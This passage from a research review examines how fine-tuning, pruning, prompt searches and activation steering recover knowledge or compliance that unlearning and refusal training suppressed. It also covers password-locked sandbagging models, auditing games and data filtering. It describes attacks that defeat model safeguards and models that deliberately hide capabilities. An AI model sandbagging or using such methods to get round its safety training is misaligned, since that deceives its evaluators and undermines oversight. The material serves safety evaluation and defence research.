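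Fine-tuning on the other four groups can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the missing answers in the fifth. Any facts that return in the fifth group must therefore have been in the weights already. The design also includes its own reference curve, since a model without those facts would stay at the guessing rate however long the training lasts.

Their definition of removal follows the same idea. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and if it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been different. After complete removal, the weights should not depend on which year was correct. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights should be zero.

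Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of questions: historical dates, MMLU subjects, the birth years of invented people, and 785 WMDP questions left after they removed overlapping ones. Each test group had 157 questions. They used plain text to make the models unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test them.

In their abstract, they report that the attack recovers 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. This figure is a minimum, since the results section shows recovery rates above 88% in every case where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They calculate the rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

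This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a model that lost all the tested knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. The correction makes the recovery somewhat smaller, but most of the knowledge was still there.

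Making the unlearning stronger did not prevent recovery. On the historical dates, one method was applied so forcefully that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

The invented birthdays provide two checks. Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never learned them, and its best score was 31.2%. They chose the best of several training settings, so luck alone should give a score a little above 25%. They also built a model that certainly retained the knowledge, by storing the birthdays in the first half of its layers, freezing those layers, and carrying out unlearning in the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 32%, and the attack brought it back to 92%.

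A failed attack would be harder to interpret. If a separate mechanism hid each fact, training on some facts might not recover the others. The method also works only for facts, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. Fine-tuning a model on half of a set of programming problems will teach it to solve many of the others, so a test of programming skill still needs a reference model.

### The same outputs from different weights

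Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built reference models, which was practical because their models were small. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on only the English.

They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. This is about the best result unlearning could achieve on an ordinary test. They also used this kind of training, called distillation, to make a network with random initial weights copy the same outputs.

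All three models now behaved alike. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and used the best result at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. The model that had started from random weights was about as slow as the reference model.

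The same thing happened with arithmetic, in models with 300 million parameters. The reference model had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. The attack taught even this model to solve about half of the multiplication and division problems, so a rising score alone would have been little evidence that the skill was already there.

The comparison is imperfect because the formerly bilingual model went through both pretraining and distillation, so it had more training in total. That extra general experience with text might have helped it learn a little faster. A fairer control would be a model with the same amount of training but no Korean before the distillation. Still, the result counts against claims based on a score at zero effort, because no test of ordinary answers could have distinguished these models.

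The experiment also suggests distillation as a defence against relearning. Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods and distilled each unlearned model into a fresh network. The fresh networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as the reference model.

How much protection distillation gave depended on how well the original unlearning had worked. The best unlearning method for arithmetic cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 80%. Distillation gave less protection after another method, which left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction.

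Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it by distillation. They multiplied its weights by 1 − α and added some random noise, where a larger α does more damage. They measured the resulting robustness as

(P_repaired − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

where P is performance after a relearning attack. A value of 0 means that the repaired model is no more robust than the unlearned one, and a value of 1 means that it is as robust as the reference model. At the strongest setting, the method matched the reference model with 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. Developers would have to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires them to sort all of it.

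The results were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. The repair used 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as the original training. With α at 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, and with α at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore used 0.25. This slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but the balance between robustness and general ability was no better than with other methods. They also had no version of Gemma that had never learned the material, so they could not tell how close they came to removing it.

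### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

A reference model shows what recovery looks like when the skill is missing. Evaluators also need a positive control, which is a model known to have the skill but not display it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made these controls in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password.

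Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

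Elicitation fell short in several ways:

- When models had to explain errors in code, fine-tuning on good explanations never reached the score that the password gave.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised scores above that model's own level but often left them far below the hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations there were.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of showing them, recovered most of the programming skill but did poorly in mathematics. The locked model there imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a right answer to reward.
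- Training on a subject outside the locked material was not very effective.

How a skill was hidden also affects how much data it takes to recover. On a small artificial task, models locked during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Because these controls are usually locked after training, they may overstate how easily evaluators could recover a skill that became hidden in some other way.

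Hofstätter and colleagues compared more elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and a harder kind made by circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking trains a model's internal activations, and not just its answers, to differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that the 2025 study found prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills but activation steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for programming.

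Le and colleagues got a different result with steering. They set the activations' position along a chosen direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a fixed pattern to the activations. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did.

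The edit contains no information about any particular question, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. Even a direction found using school science questions recovered hidden answers to WMDP questions.

They also measured a response curve, using position along the direction as the dose. Position ran from 0 (locked) to 1 (honest). One small model's score stayed low until the position approached 0.6, then rose steeply. A log-logistic curve with the same midpoint and width would have a slope h of about 8. An evaluator who stopped at 0.4 would have seen almost no recovery, even though the model was fully capable.

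Their method did not get circuit-broken models to produce coherent text again. It also needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which for the password-locked models came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Its substitute is to write the beginning of the model's answer, which requires no password. This recovers part of the skill and gives a rough picture of honest behaviour.

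### When one demonstration is too informative

Recovering a skill with a single demonstration does not prove that the skill was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which AISI researchers tested this. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password, and a blue team had to identify those two.

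The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly without training them. It then fine-tuned models on single demonstrations and got two right. This kind of training fully restored the hidden performance in both sandbagging models, but the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game.

But honest models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and a smaller model that the team knew to be honest gained as much on another test. The team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain, which biases all these figures upwards.

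Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case of teaching. Most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

A single training run can also both recover a hidden skill and teach a new one. Oak, one of the sandbagging models, gained about 35 points on a set of hacking tasks after training on a single demonstration, but the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points must have come from the training or from ability that the password did not bring out. An evaluator who treated the whole gain as hidden skill would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

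A reference model could help separate these effects, but only if it is comparable to the models being tested. The blue team's honest model had 8 billion parameters, while the sandbagging models came from a 70-billion-parameter model. Taylor and colleagues report that different honest models responded to different prompts, so comparison with the smaller model was misleading.

### Measuring what the training added

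Instead of counting demonstrations, an evaluator can estimate how much information the model absorbed from them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines such a measure:

EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L)

Here ℓ_i is the model's surprisal, in bits, on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and L is the finished model's average surprisal, also in bits, on answers to new questions. A model that assigns equal probability to four options has a surprisal of 2 bits per answer.

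Suppose two models start at 2 bits per example and finish at 0.5. If the first drops to 0.5 after four examples, its EDL is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 750 bits. The first model's small EDL suggests that training brought out a skill the model already had.

*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which a few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum score when the capability was latent. It also reports that elicitation and teaching leave different patterns in the EDL. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter holds 16 bits, ten of them could store the answers to at most 80 four-option questions,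 so most of what the models needed must have been elsewhere in the weights.

However, EDL doesn't always reflect how much skill was taught. Early training may only teach the format of the answers, which raises the EDL without adding any skill. Something that matters on very few inputs also adds little to the total, so a fine-tuning run could teach a model one rare but dangerous procedure and still have a low EDL.

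### When the difference matters

A policymaker may care only about the total cost of getting a skill, because someone who restores a model's knowledge of pathogens can do the same harm whether that knowledge was hidden or new. Savings are 85% if an attack costs $60 on the treated model and $400 on the reference model, and also if it costs $60 million and $400 million, but almost anyone can afford the first attack on either model and very few people can afford the second. Deeb and Roger say that removing information is more than safety strictly requires, because making it hard to reach may be enough.

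The distinction still matters when the attacker lacks data. Restricting access to documents about pathogens would do much more to protect a model that never learned the material than one whose knowledge of it is only suppressed.

Whether the skill is old or newly taught also affects how long a cost estimate will last. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* argues that the barrier to teaching a capability is higher and more predictable than the barrier to eliciting one. A hidden skill might cost $1 million to recover today and almost nothing once someone finds the right prompt or direction in the activations. Someone who already knows a password that unlocks the skill doesn't need to spend anything. A prompt could also release a hidden skill in a closed model without access to the weights.

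For a decision about releasing weights, the most useful comparison may be with the best model that attackers can already download. If they can teach that model the skill with just as little effort, a new release adds little risk, even if the new model has some hidden knowledge. This comparison does not measure savings, because the downloadable model may have learned the skill in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger recommend that developers say whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access. Knowing how much effort the attack takes is enough to judge a claim about access. To judge a claim of removal, an evaluator also needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, or a test on facts that the attack could not have taught.

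## How quickly does fine-tuning bring back what unlearning or refusal training suppressed?

A few dozen steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to restore what unlearning or refusal training suppressed, as Casper and colleagues reported, and a single step sometimes recovers more than half of the lost score. The curve typically rises steeply with the first small amounts of fine-tuning and then levels off. The two kinds of result need to be treated separately, because unlearning experiments measure restored knowledge and refusal-training experiments measure restored willingness to comply.

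### Hazardous biology knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method trained the model on 1,600 passages from hazardous biology papers and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. The researchers saved eight versions of the model during each run and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models to attack.

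Each model was tested with eleven attacks. Five used prompts, most of them found by an automated search. The other six changed the model itself. Two added a learned pattern to its activations, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to use the same prompt or the same change for every question, so it could not force the right answer to one particular question.

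The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best version of each method, the one that removed the most knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities. The share regained is the accuracy gained through the best attack on the model's internals, divided by the accuracy lost to unlearning. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a conversation test.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on internals | Share regained | Conversation |
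| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |

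Representation rerouting (RR, also called circuit-breaking) had the best balance of forgetting and preserved ability. Testing with prompts alone would have given a score of 28%, close to guessing, but attacks on the model's internals recovered 40 points. Only TAR resisted these attacks, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

The smallest attack was also the most informative. One step of full fine-tuning on 64 passages raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from biology papers that the makers of WMDP class as harmless, and at a maximum of 512 tokens each, they contain at most 33,000 tokens. That is very little text from which to learn that much biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

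No method had lowered the score by more than 46 points, so a gain of 25 points recovers more than half of the loss. If the original score is the ceiling, the half-recovery effort for those six methods was less than one training step. A curve plotted against training steps cannot show anything below one step, so an experimenter would have to use fewer passages or a smaller step to find the lower part of the curve.

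Che and colleagues summarise their result by saying that fine-tuning undid unlearning within 16 steps, using no more than 128 examples. However, their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The highest scores in the table may therefore have taken more than 16 steps, though this matters little for the overall finding, given what one step could do.

### Predicting prompt attacks from attacks on the weights

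Che and colleagues argue that these results are useful even for closed models, whose weights users can't change, because nobody can try every prompt. They treated their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and checked what a developer could have learned about them from the other six attacks.

Recovery after any of the gentler changes (pruning, a learned change to the model's activations, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) was a good predictor of recovery under prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for ranking the models but gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could recover. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two biology fine-tuning attacks (one low-rank and one full) raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did.

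A harder test used a secret attack from AISI that most of the team could not access. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still predicted the outcome clearly. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the secret attack for 60 of the 65 models, so it underestimated the danger for the other five.

These attacks also seem to exploit related weaknesses. The researchers analyzed a table of the gains for 65 models and 11 attacks, and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Adding attacks on model internals to a statistical model that already used prompt attacks modestly improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack. With four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

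Fine-tuning also took little compute, needing between 1 and 16 forward passes through the model and as many backward passes. GCG, one of the automated prompt searches, took at least 5,120 forward passes. The passes varied in length, so these counts compare compute only roughly, but the gap is wide.

The bound is an observed pattern and could fail for a new prompt. All 65 models descend from one original model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. The predictions also did not carry over well to a different biology test from AISI. A developer of a closed model could reasonably use the fine-tuned score as a pessimistic estimate if the test covers the capability in question.

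### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

An attacker can recover unlearned knowledge without training on the material that was removed. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

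Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied "benign relearning" on three unlearning benchmarks. After fine-tuning on public medical articles, an unlearned model gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons. After fine-tuning on general wiki pages about Harry Potter, another reproduced passages of the novels word for word. The Harry Potter result is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because a plot summary can't teach a model the exact wording of a book, whereas medical articles might contain some of the biology being tested. Hu and colleagues conclude that current methods only suppress a model's outputs.

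*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that when harmless text brings back forgotten material, similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. Topic had been the usual explanation, but it plays a limited role. For example, if the forgotten texts are all questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei?", questions of the same form about chemists might revive the answers better than an essay about those authors. When the experimenters broke up the repetitive structure of the texts to be forgotten, relearning became harder, and forgetting was faster and did less damage to other abilities.

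If this holds generally, a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can't keep a subject unlearned just by screening their data for it. "Ten examples" would also be an incomplete description of effort, so a report should include how the examples resemble the forgotten material in both form and content.

### A curve from 1 to 100 examples

Most of these experiments give one or two points on a curve. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured recovery at seven budgets for 14 unlearning methods. They started with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, and applied each method to make it forget the answers to 400 questions.

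The budget K is the number of those 400 questions, with their answers, that the attacker uses for low-rank fine-tuning. So the attacker starts with some of the forgotten material, unlike in the experiments with harmless text. Yin and colleagues test the model on forgotten questions left out of the attack. With K = 20, the attack lasts 20 steps.

They score answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the correct one. Scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical answers. The table shows six of the methods and the average of all 14.

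| Method | K = 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDU | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| UNDIAL | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| JensUn | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| CRNPO | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
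| Average of 14 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

On average, about five-sixths of the rise between 1 and 100 examples occurs by 10 examples. From 20 examples onwards, the curves are nearly flat, and several dip slightly. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore learn more from extra measurements with fewer than 10 examples than from a single run with 1,000.

The ranking of the methods changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, mostly because of PDU. After one example, PDU has the lowest score of the 14 methods and so looks the most resistant, but at 100 examples it is tied for seventh. NPO rises from joint fourth to first, JensUn falls from tenth to thirteenth, and CRNPO is last at both budgets. The rank correlation between the smallest and largest budgets is 0.82, so testing at a single budget would rank most methods roughly correctly but could badly misplace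 PDU.

Yin and colleagues do not list ROUGE-L scores at K = 0, so the table can't be used to calculate a half-recovery effort. For some methods, "recovery" is also the wrong word. Before the attack, CRNPO averaged 0.89 on four measures of how much the model still remembered, including ROUGE-L. The figures for two of the others imply that its ROUGE-L was at least 0.77, higher than any of its ROUGE-L scores after the attack. The CRNPO model had forgotten very little, and the fine-tuning apparently made its answers slightly worse.

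Part of the rise in other methods may come from style. One of the forgotten answers is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." A model that gave the wrong name in the same phrasing, "The author's full name is Chen Wei", would match five of the seven words and score 0.71. Fine-tuning on a few TOFU answers teaches this phrasing, so it could raise the score without restoring any facts. TOFU also has several questions about each author, and one answer can reveal part of another. Some facts do seem to return, since a model unlearned with GradDiff gave Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name correctly after the attack. But scoring only the names, or using Deeb and Roger's tests on independent facts, would have shown how much of the rise was knowledge. Running the same attack on a reference model would also have shown this, and TOFU makes that easy because its authors are invented.

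### Why the forgetting is shallow

Yin and colleagues did use a reference model to explain why the methods are so easy to reverse. At the point in each answer where a model is least certain, they computed the margin:

m = log p(right token) − log p(most likely wrong token)

The margin is positive when the model gives the right token a higher probability than any other. It averaged −4.0 for the reference model, which had never learned about the 400 questions, so the right token was typically about one fifty-fifth as likely as its strongest rival. After unlearning, the margins for the 14 methods were between −2.3 and −0.1, so the right token was between about one-tenth and nine-tenths as likely as its rival. The right answer was no longer the top choice, but it was much closer to the top than in the reference model. Yin and colleagues call this pattern the margin cliff, and found it in 41 of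 42 cases across three model sizes.

They trace the problem to a balance between two forces. Many unlearning methods push a token's probability down more weakly as the token becomes less likely, while the part of training that protects other abilities keeps raising the probability of patterns that forgotten and retained answers share. The model settles where the two forces cancel, so running the same method for longer does not help. For some methods, including GradDiff and RMU, the downward push does not fade this way, so they have to assume the balance rather than derive it.

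The margin predicts relearning quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the smallest model. But this figure pools the 14 original methods with 14 versions that Yin and colleagues strengthened, so some of the correlation must come from the difference between the two groups.

The strengthened versions went through a short extra phase of training that lowers the margin until it is below the reference model's. This reduced the average score after 20 examples from 0.41 to 0.18. At 100 examples the average was 0.27, so the extra training seems to have shifted the curve to the right without flattening it. It also reduced a combined measure of how well the models answered other questions, including ones about the authors they were supposed to remember, from 0.27 to 0.11.

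### Restored willingness

A similarly small amount of fine-tuning overcomes refusal training. Che and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Their fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 steps, and all of the defences were vulnerable.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 attack runs.

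StrongREJECT scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. Hossain and colleagues kept the highest-scoring setting among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This limit matters because some attacks badly damage the model. Without it, the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

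For all 21 models, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the limit. The most effective attack on 14 of them trained the model on harmful examples whose prompts put helpfulness in conflict with safety. It averaged 0.84, only slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, which averaged 0.81 to 0.82. Greater model size gave no protection in a separate, smaller trial that used 64 harmful examples and a search over 30 settings. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in that trial, and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

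These scores are about refusal; nobody had tried to remove knowledge from the 21 models. They don't show whether the answers are correct, and they combine a model's willingness to answer with its competence. After the attacks, instruction-tuned Llama models scored higher than their base models even though both refused about equally often, apparently because the instruction-tuned models gave better answers. Tampering also doesn't account for all of the harmfulness, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack.

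*TamperBench* gives a worst case for each model, which is what someone deciding whether to release the weights most needs to know. It does not give a curve, so a model that took two steps to reach 0.85 would look the same as one that needed the longest run in the search.

### When a damaged model looks resistant

A model that can't answer anything won't show recovered knowledge either. TAR, the one method that resisted Che and colleagues' attacks, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The resulting model's conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. In *TamperBench*, a published version of TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but also lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 45% to about 18%. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

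Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, offer a way to recognise such cases. They used various methods to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material, then fine-tuned 11 of the resulting models with the same budget to bring the knowledge back. They also measured how much unlearning had changed each model's sensitivity to different kinds of text, meaning how strongly its prediction errors respond to small changes in each weight.

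| State after unlearning | Methods | Change in sensitivity on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 11% to 15% | 0 to 1.2 |

The last column alone doesn't show whether a method resists relearning. Six methods regained little, but three of them had removed nothing to regain, and the other three had damaged the model so broadly that its accuracy fell by as much on related harmless subjects as on hazardous ones. The methods in the middle row regained the most, and they were the only ones that had changed the hazardous knowledge while leaving the rest of the model working.

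Across the 11 models, those whose sensitivity on the hazardous texts changed more also tended to relearn more (a rank correlation of 0.65). The sample is small, and Ataee and Triantafillou say that their measure does not show whether knowledge has gone. A simpler precaution is to report the score before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack, along with a test of general ability at each stage. Readers can then use the first two scores to check whether unlearning had any effect, and the general test to check whether the model's overall ability collapsed.

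Collapse doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. GD in this table is the same kind of method as GradDiff, which trains a model to do badly on the hazardous text and well on other text. Che and colleagues' GradDiff model was also barely fluent, yet their best attack brought back 42 points. That model still scored 52% on MMLU, so it was probably less damaged than the GD model, and their attacks may have been better suited to repairing it.

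Yin and colleagues' strengthened version of RMU scored no more than 0.03 at every budget up to 50 examples, and then 0.32 at 100. An evaluator who stopped at 50 examples would have called it the safest or second-safest of the 14. Before the attack, this model was close to guessing on MMLU, at 27%, and scored zero for answering other TOFU questions, so the fine-tuning may have needed more than 50 examples just to make it coherent again. PDU could be a milder case of this. It was the only one of the original 14 methods that scored zero on the other TOFU questions, although its MMLU score was nearly normal.

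### Weak attacks and lucky runs

The attack's settings can also change the conclusion about a sound model. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples in the training data. The attack reached a harmfulness score of 0.56 on the undefended model and 0.07 on the defended one, after a search for the defence's best settings. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or of the other defence in this trial kept the score below 0.82.

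A developer who published only the weak test would be reporting a true result. The defence may be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where it can limit the number of training steps and screen the data, but it does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

The rank of the correction that the attack learns, which is the number of columns in the matrix B, also matters. Yin and colleagues' strengthened version of another method, SimNPO, scored 0.03 after low-rank fine-tuning on 20 examples at rank 8. Increasing the rank to 32 with the same number of examples raised the score to 0.27, while using 100 examples at rank 8 raised it only to 0.07. For most of the unstrengthened methods, however, the higher rank made the attack slightly less effective, so evaluators can't adopt a single "strong" setting for every model.

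The kind of attack can also reverse a comparison between unlearning methods. Yin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and learned a soft prompt, a string of 100 artificial tokens placed before the question. After 200 steps, models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO scored only 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.43 and 0.35 after fine-tuning on 20 examples. On SimNPO and CRNPO, the soft prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. Someone who used only soft prompts would conclude that GradDiff and NPO were far safer than the other two, but under fine-tuning GradDiff and SimNPO differ by only 0.03.

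Fine-tuning results can vary by chance even when every setting stays the same. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that a new random seed or a small change in the attack's implementation could break defences that had seemed durable. Suppose an attack succeeds with 30% of seeds. An evaluator who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, and one who runs it five times still has a 17% chance of never seeing it fail. An attacker who runs it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When each run takes only a few minutes, as many of these do, the number of seeds should count as part of the elicitation effort, along with the number of steps.

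## How much effort does it take when the data were never in training?

Data filtering should give a slower recovery curve than suppression, because the model has no stored skill for the attack to restore. After unlearning, a few examples can bring back answers that the examples don't contain. If the model never saw the material, the attacker has to teach it, and the model can't learn the facts faster than the fine-tuning text supplies them. Suppose a collection of 100 million tokens contains the answers to 1,000 test questions, evenly spaced. After the first million tokens, even a perfect learner would have seen only 10 of the answers.

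In practice, models can learn faster than this. Every filter misses some material, and facts are seldom fully independent, so a model trained on general biology can infer some of what was filtered out.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found the expected difference in the shape of the curves in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data of small language models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared the results with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. The RMU model's error on medical text started about three times as high as that of their most thoroughly filtered model, but it fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps. The filtered models improved gradually, so comparing only the starting scores would have favored RMU, the weaker safeguard.

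### The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested larger models for longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a higher-quality mix with extra specialist text. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 9.36% of the final mix. Their weak filter did the same to the main collection, but in the final mix it kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of that mix.

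The blocklist terms came from the 24,453 biology papers that accompany the WMDP test, and the fine-tuning attack used the same papers. The attacker therefore had text that closely matched both the filter and the test, which few real attackers would have.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model, because earlier work had found circuit-breaking to be the most resistant unlearning method. They also tested a second version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

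The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, little more than it would get by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore relied on their reduced multiple-choice set and on a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions. In the cloze test, the model never sees the options together, and the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to each answer separately. Before any attack, the filtered models scored at chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, circuit-breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

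Under fine-tuning, the order changed, and the filtered models were the most resistant on both tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models outperformed existing unlearning methods by more than a factor of ten. A filtered model is also the kind of reference model needed to calculate savings. If a suppressed model needs less than a tenth of the filtered model's effort to reach the same score, its savings are above 90%, so most of what it "relearns" was already there.

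The attack's 305 million tokens came from two passes through the same papers. Only about the first 5,000 of its 10,000 steps therefore used new text, and the rest repeated it.

The clearest contrast came from fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid circuit-breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This would be expected if the articles contain few of the answers and the filtered models have no hidden knowledge to recover.

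### Exceptions, and answers in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found one attack that worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. They learned a single perturbation to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. Multiple-choice scores rose, but cloze scores did not. They suspect the perturbation taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

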